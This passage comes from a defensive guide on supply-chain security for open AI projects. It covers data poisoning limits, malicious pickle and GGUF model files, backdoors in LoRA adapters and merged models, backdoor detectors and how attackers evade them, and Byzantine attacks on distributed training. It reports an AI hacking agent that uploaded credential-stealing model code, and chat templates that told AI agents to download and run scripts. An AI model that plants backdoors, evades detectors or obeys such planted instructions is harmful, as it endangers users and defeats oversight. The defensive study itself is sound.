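|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Changes made after the distributor recorded the file | Files that were malicious from the start | Losing files that changed harmlessly |
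| Delayed snapshots | Vandalism that editors notice during the delay | Subtle edits, and pages few people watch | Slightly older data |
| Per-contributor limits | One account supplying all the poison | Sock puppets | Less data from the most active honest people |
| Agreement among raters | A lone dishonest rater | Raters who work together | Several times as many ratings |
| Filtering | Crude or repetitive poison | Poison that looks like ordinary data | Losing some good data |
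| Records of who supplied what | Nothing by itself, but they make removal possible | Data from before the records began | Storage, and some loss of privacy |

Content hashes are easy to use when a project keeps its own copy of the data. It can download each file once, record the hash and give every later user the same file. This avoids the losses that Conceptual Captions would have had, but copyright sometimes prevents a project from sharing copies.

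**Delayed snapshots** give volunteers time to find vandalism. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a while and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that editors undo about 50 per cent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore leave about a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot, and few AI projects need a copy of Wikipedia that is current to the hour.

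**Per-contributor limits** should be a fixed number of examples, because a percentage lets each person add more poison as the dataset grows. In a collection of a million documents, a 1 per cent limit would let one person supply 10,000, which is 40 times the 250 that were enough to poison the models in Souly's study. With a limit of 25 documents, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply 250. The limit is most useful where accounts are hard to create, and maintainers can raise it for people they know well.

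Limiting each account also helps protect leaderboards. If each account could enter only 100 questions a day, one account would take more than five years to enter the 206,000 questions in Huang's example. A hundred accounts could do it in three weeks, so the site would also have to look for accounts that always help the same model.

A project can check **agreement among raters** by showing the same pair of answers to several people. Suppose that 5 per cent of raters are malicious and always vote together for the wrong answer, while honest raters always choose correctly. With one rater per pair, 5 per cent of the results would be wrong. With a majority vote among three randomly chosen raters, about 0.7 per cent would be wrong. Real raters often disagree honestly, so a project shouldn't treat every unusual vote as sabotage. It can save money by repeating only the ratings that affect safety and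 the ratings on questions that the raters wrote themselves.

Filtering removes a lot of junk but has done badly against careful poisoning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried several filters, including a language model that judged each example. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive filters even when the defender knows how the attack works.

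Clarke's results help explain why checking examples one at a time isn't enough, because the danger can come from their combination. Filters that look for patterns across a whole collection may do better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for images and captions that suppressed many of the attacks in its tests. But it also removed good data from unpoisoned collections, and an attacker who knows about the filter can adapt to it.

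A small project should probably start with records and numerical limits, because they take fairly little effort and don't depend on recognising malicious examples. Records need to begin on the first day, because a project usually can't work out later who supplied what.

### Removing one contributor's data

To remove one person's data, a project needs to know which account supplied each item, when it arrived and which versions of the dataset included it. It also needs a list of the models trained on each version. The records can use an account number instead of a name, with any personal details stored separately.

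Copies and rewritten versions make contributed data harder to remove. Developers often use a language model to rewrite web text into cleaner training material, and in Graf's tests, about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived this. The records should link every rewritten or translated item to its original, so that deleting one also deletes the other.

A leaderboard site can easily correct for bad votes by deleting them and recalculating the ranking. Removing a bad example from a dataset protects future models but doesn't change models already trained on it, because the example's influence is spread across their weights and there is no known part to delete.

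How a project recovers from poisoned data depends on which stage of training used it. If the poisoned data was used for fine-tuning, the project can return to the weights it saved before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage. If it was in the ratings, the project has to train a new reward model, then repeat the training that used the old one.

Poison in the pretraining data is much harder to fix. Developers normally shuffle this data, so 250 poisoned documents would be scattered throughout the run. On average, the first would appear after only 0.4 per cent of training. A version saved before that point would be almost useless, so the project would have to start again.

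Further training on clean data is cheaper than retraining and may weaken a backdoor, as it did in Souly's language-switching test. But nobody can confirm that the backdoor is gone without knowing its trigger. Retraining is the only dependable remedy when a model has learned from poisoned data, no useful earlier version is clean, and a hidden backdoor could do serious harm. A project that can't afford to retrain can withdraw the model, or warn its users and advise them not to let the model run commands without a person's approval.

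## Accepting model files and adapters

A project that starts from someone else's model or adapter relies on training that its members did not observe. The file may run malicious code as soon as a computer loads it, or it may load safely but contain a backdoor in its weights. A safer file format prevents many of the attacks that run code, but it does not protect against backdoored weights, which no test reliably detects.

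### How loading a model can run code

Many models still use pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Most are harmless, such as creating a list and adding numbers to it, but one kind imports a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments taken from the file. Pickle needs both to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands and give it a command. The command runs when the victim loads the model, even if they never use it. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes real files on Hugging Face that did this.

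*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 (9.3 per cent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A project that refused every pickle file would therefore exclude some reputable models.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers and a header that describes them. It has no instruction for importing or calling a function. If a project needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, one person can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or tokens, and everyone else can use the converted copy.

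Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused to load a pickle file that imports anything outside an approved list. This is a useful second defence, but such lists also block harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which a similar tool, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. A determined attacker may also get around the list. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun built test files that evaded PyTorch's restrictions and many scanners (*ShadowPickle*, 2026).

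### What the scanners missed

Surveys have found malicious models on Hugging Face, but few compared with the total. Pradhan and colleagues cite a survey that found 91 among about 760,000, and Verma and Patel cite a count by the security company JFrog of 400 among more than a million. The two searches used different methods, so the higher count doesn't show that the problem grew.

Hugging Face scans uploads with several tools, including PickleScan, which looks for dangerous imports. In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two malicious PyTorch models that PickleScan hadn't flagged. PyTorch normally packs its files as ZIP archives, but these used 7z, which probably explains why PickleScan missed them. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, PyTorch's usual loading function couldn't open them either, which would have limited the number of victims.

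ReversingLabs also describes the pickle files as broken, but a broken file can still be dangerous. Python carries out the instructions as it reads them, so a command near the start can run before Python reaches the fault.

PickleScan worked from a list of forbidden functions, so an attacker needs only one dangerous function that isn't on the list to evade it. A stricter list can cause more false alarms. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 697 harmless models, it wrongly flagged 177 (25 per cent). They also inspected 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a suspicious function for a legitimate purpose.

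Their own scanner, DITTO, traces how a file would use each function it imports, without running the file, and uses a language model to classify that use as malicious or harmless. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless ones. That rate would mean about 67 false alarms across the 9,544 pickle files in their survey, compared with about 2,400 for PickleScan. The researchers assembled the test themselves and included attacks they had invented, so DITTO may do worse against attackers who have studied it.

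A repository's popularity is a poor substitute for scanning its files. Claw Times reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a fake OpenAI repository that spread password-stealing malware and showed 244,000 downloads. That figure may have been inflated, and most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, October 2026) reported many fake copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

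### Code shipped beside the weights

Some model repositories include their own Python code because the standard libraries don't support the model's design. A user can run this code by loading the model with the `trust_remote_code` option. The code can run regardless of the format of the weights, because it is in separate files and runs before the program reads any weights.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that JFrog investigated on 24 November 2026. An AI hacking agent had uploaded a fake Llama model with code to steal passwords and keys from the servers that loaded it. The code was in both the accompanying Python files and two pickle files. PyTorch's default settings would have blocked the pickle files, but not the Python files if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`.

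Five hours later, the same account published a second model with malicious Python code and no weights. A pickle scanner had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, although the agent had tested the first model on its own machine and published its own keys.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is safest. A project that must turn it on should review the Python files like any other code from an outsider and pin the exact commit it reviewed. The machine that loads the model should have no access to valuable secrets.

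A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. It can be dangerous even with `trust_remote_code` off, because it can add instructions that the user never sees. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found five malicious models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers.

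Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which had hidden a Windows program for controlling a victim's computer at the end of each file. The program did nothing at first, since software that loads GGUF files ignores anything after the weights. On 26 November, a few days after the uploads, the account changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract and start the hidden program. Anyone who had checked only the templates before then would have found nothing wrong.

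The templates from the other account, timdedid, inserted a false system message when a trigger phrase appeared, instructing any AI agent that could run commands to download and run a script. This is a backdoor in the ordinary sense, although the weights may be clean.

The five models were downloaded 2,428 times, possibly by fewer people. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled them but that a copy of one remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models. The scan covered all 3.27 million public model repositories, but only 226,310 held GGUF files, so it provides little evidence about how many malicious pickle files remain.

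Safetensors would have prevented half of the Mir2k attack, because its loader rejects files with extra data after the weights. It wouldn't have stopped the malicious templates, which safetensors models keep in a separate file. Reviewers should review templates, and every later change to them, as they would code.

The safety of data-only formats also depends on the program that reads them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two tools for saving and loading models, let a malicious file run commands. Projects need to keep their loading software up to date even if they never use pickle.

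### How fine-tuning plants a backdoor

An attacker can add a backdoor to a working model by fine-tuning it on many normal examples and a few poisoned ones that pair a trigger with the attacker's chosen response. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the answers in the examples more likely, so the model learns that response while staying useful.

Most adapters use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged. For each weight matrix W that it affects, the adapter stores two much smaller matrices, A and B, and the model then uses

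W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, a common size, stores about 131,000 numbers for it, or 0.8 per cent as many. This makes adapters cheap to train and easy to share, but it still leaves enough room for a backdoor.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested a backdoor in an adapter that turned a small Qwen model into a filter. The filter was meant to protect other AI systems from prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the text those systems read. The clean training set had 546 examples. Adding 25 poisoned ones made the filter let through every malicious test prompt that began with a reference to a particular internet standard. On prompts without the reference, its accuracy was 95.7 per cent, the same as the clean adapter's. With ten poisoned examples, the backdoor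 almost never worked.

The trigger was broader than the attacker had specified. References to other standards in the same RFC series set off the backdoor 96 per cent of the time, while similar references to other kinds of standards did so 17 per cent of the time. A tester who tried many official-looking citations might therefore miss the backdoor unless one of them was to an RFC.

### Backdoors that survive sharing and merging

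Users often combine adapters, such as one for mathematics and one for polite customer service. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (2024), an early study of backdoored adapters, Liu, Liu and colleagues made adapters that mentioned Amazon when someone asked about OpenAI. The backdoor worked in 85 per cent of answers with a coding adapter and 92.5 per cent with a mathematics adapter, and neither adapter became noticeably worse at its advertised task.

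The backdoor was mostly in the adapter's feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Removing these layers from the mathematics adapter reduced the backdoor's success rate from 92.5 to 35 per cent without lowering the adapter's test score. But an attacker can also merge a backdoor in the feed-forward layers with somebody else's useful adapter for the attention layers, which relate words to one another. The two hardly interfere because they change different parts of the model.

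*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated an attack of this kind on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 99 prompts designed to get harmful answers. The model refused 98 to 99 per cent of them before the adapters were merged and 9 to 10 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy on the useful task changed by about one percentage point or less. Merging the adapters required no further training.

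Developers also merge whole models that were fine-tuned from the same original. They subtract the original weights from each fine-tuned version, combine the differences, and add the result back to the original. Merging can weaken a backdoor in one model because the other models' changes dilute it. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could prevent this by isolating the weight changes responsible for the backdoor and amplifying them before uploading the model.

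In one experiment, a backdoored version of Llama-3-8B was merged with two clean ones, using four merging methods. The attacker didn't know which method the user would choose or what the clean models were for.

| | Ordinary backdoor | Amplified backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Success before merging | 100% | 100% |
| Success after merging | 0% | 91.8% to 100% |
| Accuracy on normal inputs after merging, compared with a clean merge | Between 10 points lower and about equal | Between 3 points lower and 1 point higher |

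The amplified backdoor also worked on the tasks of the two clean models, so inspecting those models would not have revealed the danger. The backdoor used a rare word to trigger a fixed, harmless response, which is easier to plant than a complicated attack. Even so, a project shouldn't rely on merging to clean a suspicious model.

### A theoretical limit on detection

Better testing may never catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors if some widely used assumptions in cryptography are true. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. Their two main results cover different models and different kinds of tester.

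| | The tester can only run the model | The tester can also read the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories | Two types of simple classifier with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain hidden patterns in random-looking data are hard to find |
| What the tester can't do | Find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | Distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

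An attacker can make a model check its input for a hidden digital signature and change its answer only if the signature is valid. For a tester who can only run the model, finding an input that triggers the change would be as hard as forging a signature. Someone who could read the weights might notice the added signature check.

The second result is more surprising because the attacker uses clean data and the normal training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer. The numbers look random but contain a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's answer by slightly changing the input.

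This second proof doesn't cover LoRA adapters or transformers, the much larger networks behind today's language models. It also concerns backdoors built specifically to be undetectable. An attacker who just adds poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set may leave traces that a tester can find, and detectors for open-weight models look for them.

### What current detectors can find

Some detectors run the suspect model. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* has the model generate text without a prompt, because it may have memorised some of its poisoned training examples and may reproduce the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* instead puts many phrases in front of ordinary prompts and looks for unusual changes in the answers.

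Other methods examine the weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026) calculated 20 statistics for each adapter, mainly measures of how strongly its changes concentrate in a few directions, then trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model family. *TokenScanner* (2026) searches an image model's whole vocabulary for words that might be triggers in an adapter.

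Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, subtracted a trusted base model's weights from a fine-tuned version's and used a script to list the words most affected by the difference. A language model read this one-page list along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The backdoor made the fine-tuned model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. One list showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model would normally write "test", the ending of the correct address.

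The figures for Microsoft's scanner in the table come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Detector | What it tested | Backdoors found | False alarms | Backdoors it was tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack | Language models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Those with a fixed output |
| Bulut | Full fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | A changed web address |
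| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters for three model families | 50 of 50 per family | 0 of 50 per family | Two fixed text triggers |
| *TokenScanner* | Adapters for image models | 96.55% | 10.95% | Seven types of attack on image models |

Even a perfect score on a small test leaves a detector's error rate uncertain. If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, its actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, so a detector with that rate would raise thousands of false alarms if it scanned them all.

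Detectors can also fail when the model or the backdoor changes. Bulut's method missed all 12 backdoors that altered one character of an address and all 48 backdoored adapters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a statistic based on weights separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but did little better than chance for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method that ran the model worked on both models.

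Backdoors can have triggers other than fixed phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that depend on who is speaking, and describes earlier work in which further fine-tuning was the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's method on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

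An attacker who knows how a detector works can train a model to evade it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. But when Khilar trained models to evade detection, the method's rule for choosing the most suspicious word failed, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights. Bulut and Puertolas Merenciano's team didn't test such attackers.

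A project that has the base model can start with a check from Bulut's study that takes less computation. It runs the base and fine-tuned models on a few normal tasks and lists the words that fine-tuning has made more likely. With six tasks and no trigger, the check revealed 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had apparently made the attacker's address slightly more likely even in ordinary use. A reviewer still needs to know what the fine-tuning was for, because a legitimate switch to a new address could produce the same change.

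No result from these detectors justifies letting an unknown model send payments or run commands without a person's approval.

### Signatures, training records and repeated training

Evidence about where a model came from can narrow down who could have planted a backdoor in it, much as signatures and attestations do for software releases.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
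| A signature on the model file | Which key or account signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the signer planted a backdoor, or unknowingly passed one on |
| A published training record | What data, code and settings the publisher claims to have used | Whether the claim is true |
| A successful repeat of the fine-tuning | That the published data, code and settings do produce these weights | Whether the base model or the data was already poisoned |

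**Model signing** protects against someone replacing a file on a download site. Verma and Patel report that developers rarely sign models and that a signature doesn't always cover the weights or the software the model depends on. A signature should cover every file that affects the model's behaviour, including the chat template and any Python code. Signing doesn't protect against a malicious publisher. The Mir2k account, for example, could have validly signed both versions of its templates.

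**Training records** let other people look for problems. Verma and Patel propose a standard record that would include the data sources, the fine-tuning history, a hash of the weights and the results of tests for hidden triggers. The record for a merged model should list every model that went into it, so that if one turns out to be malicious, users can identify the merged models that contain it. A dishonest publisher can leave poisoned examples out of the record, and nobody can detect the omission from the record alone.

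**Reproducible fine-tuning** can expose that kind of lie. Another person fine-tunes the same base model according to the record and compares the resulting weights with the published ones. An exact match requires the same software, the same order of examples and the same random numbers. The publisher also has to choose settings that make graphics processors add numbers in the same order each time. Otherwise the order may vary, causing tiny rounding differences, and a small deliberate change could pass as one of them.

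Retraining a large model is too expensive for most projects, but training an adapter is much cheaper. Each adapter in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* needed at most 200 training steps on one small machine. A project could therefore ask contributors for their data and training code instead of a finished adapter, and train the adapter itself. The project should also choose the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that controlling them is enough to plant a backdoor in some models.

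Reviewers would then have to check text instead of weights. The poisoned training set for the prompt-injection filter had 571 examples, which one person could read in under ten hours at a minute each. The 25 malicious examples would be fairly easy to spot, because each was an obvious attack labelled as harmless and began with the same odd reference. Larger datasets and subtler poisoning would be much harder to review, but the project would know exactly what data the adapter was trained on and could retrain it without any examples it came to distrust.

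## Training on computers owned by strangers

Training an AI model takes a lot of computing power, which volunteer projects often lack. A project can borrow some from strangers, but then it has to decide which of their results to trust. It could check the results by repeating every calculation, but that would take as much computing power as the strangers had supplied.

### One round of training

In the simplest arrangement, a central server holds the model and sends every worker the current weights. Each worker runs the model on a different batch of training data and calculates an update, which is a list of small changes, one for each weight, that would reduce the errors on that batch. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

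Averaging is sensible when everyone is honest, because it smooths out the differences between batches. But Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine worker can make the average come out as anything they like. Suppose there are n workers, the attacker knows the other updates, V₁ to Vₙ₋₁, and wants the average to be U. The attacker sends

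nU − (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ₋₁).

When the server adds up all the updates, the honest ones cancel out and leave nU. Dividing by n gives U.

For example, suppose nine honest workers each send +1 for one of the weights, and a tenth worker, the attacker, wants the average to be −5. The attacker sends 10 × (−5) − 9, or −59. The ten numbers add up to −50, so their average is −5, and the weight moves five times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

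The attacker doesn't need to know the honest updates exactly. An attacker who guessed that they added up to 8 would send −58, and the average would be −4.9. Giving some workers more weight than others doesn't help, since the attacker can allow for the weights. The server could ignore the attacker's update, but only if it knew which worker was the attacker.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust combining rules limit how far a few extreme updates can move the result. The simplest is the median, which takes the middle value for each weight. In the example, the median of nine +1s and one −59 is still +1.

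The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. If the server drops one value at each end, it discards the −59 and one +1 from an honest contributor, and the remaining eight average +1.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, chooses one worker's entire update. To allow for f Byzantine workers among n, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it, then picks the update with the lowest total. With ten workers and f = 1, each honest update in the example has a total of zero, because its seven nearest neighbours are identical to it. The attacker's total is 7 × 60², or 25,200.

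*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions of the median and trimmed mean as defenses against Byzantine workers. Each rule works only up to a certain number of such workers.

| Rule | Limit on Byzantine workers | Most it tolerates among 10 | Most it tolerates among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Median | Fewer than half | 4 | 49 |
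| Trimmed mean | No more than the number dropped at each end, which must be fewer than half | 4 | 49 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 must be less than n | 3 | 48 |

Krum wastes honest work, since with 100 workers it discards 99 updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a modified version that can average several updates and tolerates Byzantine workers as long as they make up less than half of the total.

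Byzantine workers can still do damage when a training method tolerates them. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives an upper limit on the error for a slightly modified form of Krum. The limit is proportional to 1 + f/(n − 2f), where n is the number of workers and f is the number that are Byzantine. With 100 workers, it is about 23 times as high when 49 are Byzantine as when ten are.

Yin and colleagues also proved that some damage is unavoidable. For one class of fairly simple learning problems, and ignoring constant factors, no method can guarantee an error below

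(1/√d) × (α + 1/√n),

where each of n workers has d training examples and α is the Byzantine share. If everyone is honest, going from 100 workers to 10,000 cuts this limit to a tenth. If 20 per cent are Byzantine, the part in the second bracket only falls from 0.3 to 0.21. Recruiting more volunteers therefore helps much less if the same proportion of them are malicious.

### Small lies and honest differences

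The median is less safe than the example with nine identical updates suggests, because honest workers normally train on different batches and so send different updates. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though most of the workers are honest.

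Attackers can also avoid extreme values. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) considers an attacker who controls 24 of 50 workers and has them all send the same slightly wrong value. If just two honest workers happen to send values further out in the same direction, the attacker's value becomes the median. The false value looks plausible, but the error can build up over many rounds.

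The same kind of attack worked against Krum. Among the millions of numbers in an honest update, a few are always far from the average, so a false update that is slightly wrong everywhere can look more typical than any honest one. In the team's experiments, attackers who controlled 20 per cent of the workers cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50 per cent. In other tests, they planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. They didn't need to see the honest updates, because they could estimate the normal range from their own workers' data.

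Combining rules have even more trouble when workers have different kinds of data. Suppose seven workers train on English text and send +1 for some weight, while three train on Polish and send −2. The average is 0.1, a compromise between the languages, but the median is +1, the same as if the Polish workers had sent nothing. The wide spread of honest values also makes an attacker's values harder to detect.

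Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found that most defences assumed all workers had the same kind of data, and designed attacks that exploited this assumption. Their partial remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule to the group averages. This mixes updates from different kinds of data, such as Polish and English text, but it can also increase the share of bad inputs. If two of ten workers are Byzantine and the server groups the workers in pairs, two of the five averages may be bad, which raises the share from 20 to 40 per cent.

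A project that trains on public data can mostly avoid the problem by giving every worker a random sample of the same dataset. This also lets someone else repeat a worker's calculation.

### Random checks and bans

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for open collaborations in which workers check one another, with no trusted server. Every worker has access to all the training data, and a public random number determines which examples each worker uses in each round.

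Before sharing an update, a worker publishes a hash of it, so they can't change it later without others noticing. The workers then jointly generate a random number, which decides who will check whom. Attackers can't predict or influence this choice. Each checker repeats the other worker's calculation. If a checker reports a difference, all the other workers repeat the calculation too, and ban either the worker who sent a false update or the checker who made a false accusation. A robust rule for combining updates limits the damage an update can do before anyone checks it.

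The researchers tested the system on an image classifier with 16 workers, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then all attacked at once. The system usually banned all seven within 150 steps, and the model recovered its accuracy. Two checkers per step were enough for every attack in the tests, and checking took up an eighth of the computing power. The design depends on an honest majority, since a malicious majority could outvote the honest workers.

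The value of random checks depends on how often an attacker cheats. If a project checks a share p of all tasks, chosen at random, and somebody submits k false results, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 5 per cent of tasks checked, the project would catch someone who submits 50 false results about 92 per cent of the time.

| False results | Chance of catching at least one if the project checks 1% | If it checks 5% | If it checks 20% |
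|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

The formula assumes that a check always detects a false result. It also counts a late discovery as a success, although 49 false results may already have affected the model. Random checks therefore work well against somebody who has to cheat repeatedly, but much less well against an attack that needs only a few false results.

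Multiple identities weaken bans in particular. If one person sends 50 false results, each from a different fake account, checking 5 per cent of results will probably catch at least one, but on average it will expose only two or three of the accounts, leaving the person free to keep using the other 47 or so.

Gorbunov and colleagues respond by requiring each new worker to complete many rounds of honest calculations before the system uses any of their updates. Somebody who wants 50 identities must supply 50 workers' worth of computing during this trial, so an attacker's influence depends on their computing power instead of the number of accounts they open. An attacker with enough computing power can still complete the trial and then turn malicious, much as Jia Tan did after gaining trust at XZ Utils.

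### What recent open runs checked

Early attempts to train large language models over the internet mostly avoided these problems by choosing who could take part. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, both used approved participants. Three later runs let anyone with suitable hardware join.

| Run | Model size | Known participation | What outsiders supplied | Main check |
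|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion parameters | 15 updates combined per round | Updates | Effect on the model's errors |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 18 contributors early in the run | Answers to training problems | Partial repetition by trusted machines |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least 70 participants over the run | Updates | Effect on the model's errors |

#### INTELLECT-2

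The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in 2025 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, a machine with four consumer graphics cards was enough to take part. Clark (2025), who writes the newsletter Import AI, counted 18 contributors in April, during the run.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company had outsiders only generate answers to mathematics and coding problems, while trusted machines used those answers to calculate the updates. Because strangers never sent changes to the weights, they couldn't use the −59 trick.

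For each answer, the worker also sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A trusted machine could run the finished answer through the model and compare the fingerprints, allowing for small differences between graphics cards. Checking an answer this way was up to 100 times as fast as generating it, because a model can process a whole text at once but has to generate it one token at a time. The company saved more time by checking only a random selection of answers.

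Most of the other checks dealt with ways to get paid for less work. A worker could save money by using a smaller model, so the trusted machines looked for answers that the full model would have been unlikely to write. A worker could also save money by stopping an answer early, so the machines checked whether the ending was plausible. To prevent workers from choosing easy problems, the system used each worker's account address and the stage of the run to select their problems. If a worker's file failed, the worker paid a penalty and lost their place in the run.

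A penalty has to be fairly large to deter cheating when only some work gets checked. Suppose cheating on a task saves a worker $1 and the project checks 5 per cent of tasks. Cheating loses the worker money on average only if the penalty is more than $20. The same penalty may not deter a saboteur, who expects to lose money and may consider $20 a reasonable price for getting a false result accepted.

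#### Covenant-72B

Updates were harder to check in Covenant-72B because outsiders calculated them. Each participant needed about eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which cost far more than consumer graphics cards. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates.

In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, the checking system they first used for the much smaller Templar-1B. A validator, a machine that scores other people's work, measures the model's errors on some training data, applies one participant's update and measures the errors again. An update that reduces the errors gets a good score. The validator can test only a few participants in each round, so it keeps a running ranking, similar to chess ratings.

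A participant could copy somebody else's update and still get a good score, so Gauntlet assigns each participant their own data and tests their update on both that data and a random selection. Training on the assigned data should usually improve the model more on that data than on the random selection. Copied updates usually don't show this difference, and the scores of participants who submit them fall over time.

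Gauntlet also squares the scores before dividing payments. In a simplified example, one participant with a score of 10 earns ten times as much as ten participants with a score of 1 together. This discourages people from splitting their machines between several identities to earn more, but a saboteur cares about influence rather than pay. Covenant-72B combined at most 20 updates per round, so a saboteur with five accepted identities could have had a quarter of the influence, using about 40 B200 processors.

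Before combining the updates, the system scaled each one so that no unusually large update could dominate. In the earlier example, this would have turned −59 into −1 and made the average +0.8. According to the 2025 paper, Gauntlet may still miss some malicious behaviour, and a participant with a good ranking may get one bad update into the model before their score falls.

There is little evidence of cheating in these runs. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the system used updates from only 16.9. Lidin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to poor-quality work and suspected copying. The limit of 20 per round explains some of the rest, and they don't say how many participants cheated on purpose. In their report on INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues explain how the system removed workers but not how many it removed.

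Even when anyone can join a training run as a worker, a single party may control the checks. Covenant-72B relied on Bittensor, a blockchain network that recorded the scores and distributed the payments. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* reports that the company behind the model later left Bittensor, alleging that one person, Jacob Steeves, still had authority over it. The dispute was about governance rather than false updates, but anyone who controls the validators can decide whose work counts. Volunteers and users should ask who can change the scoring rules and who would notice a change.

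### When each worker holds part of the model

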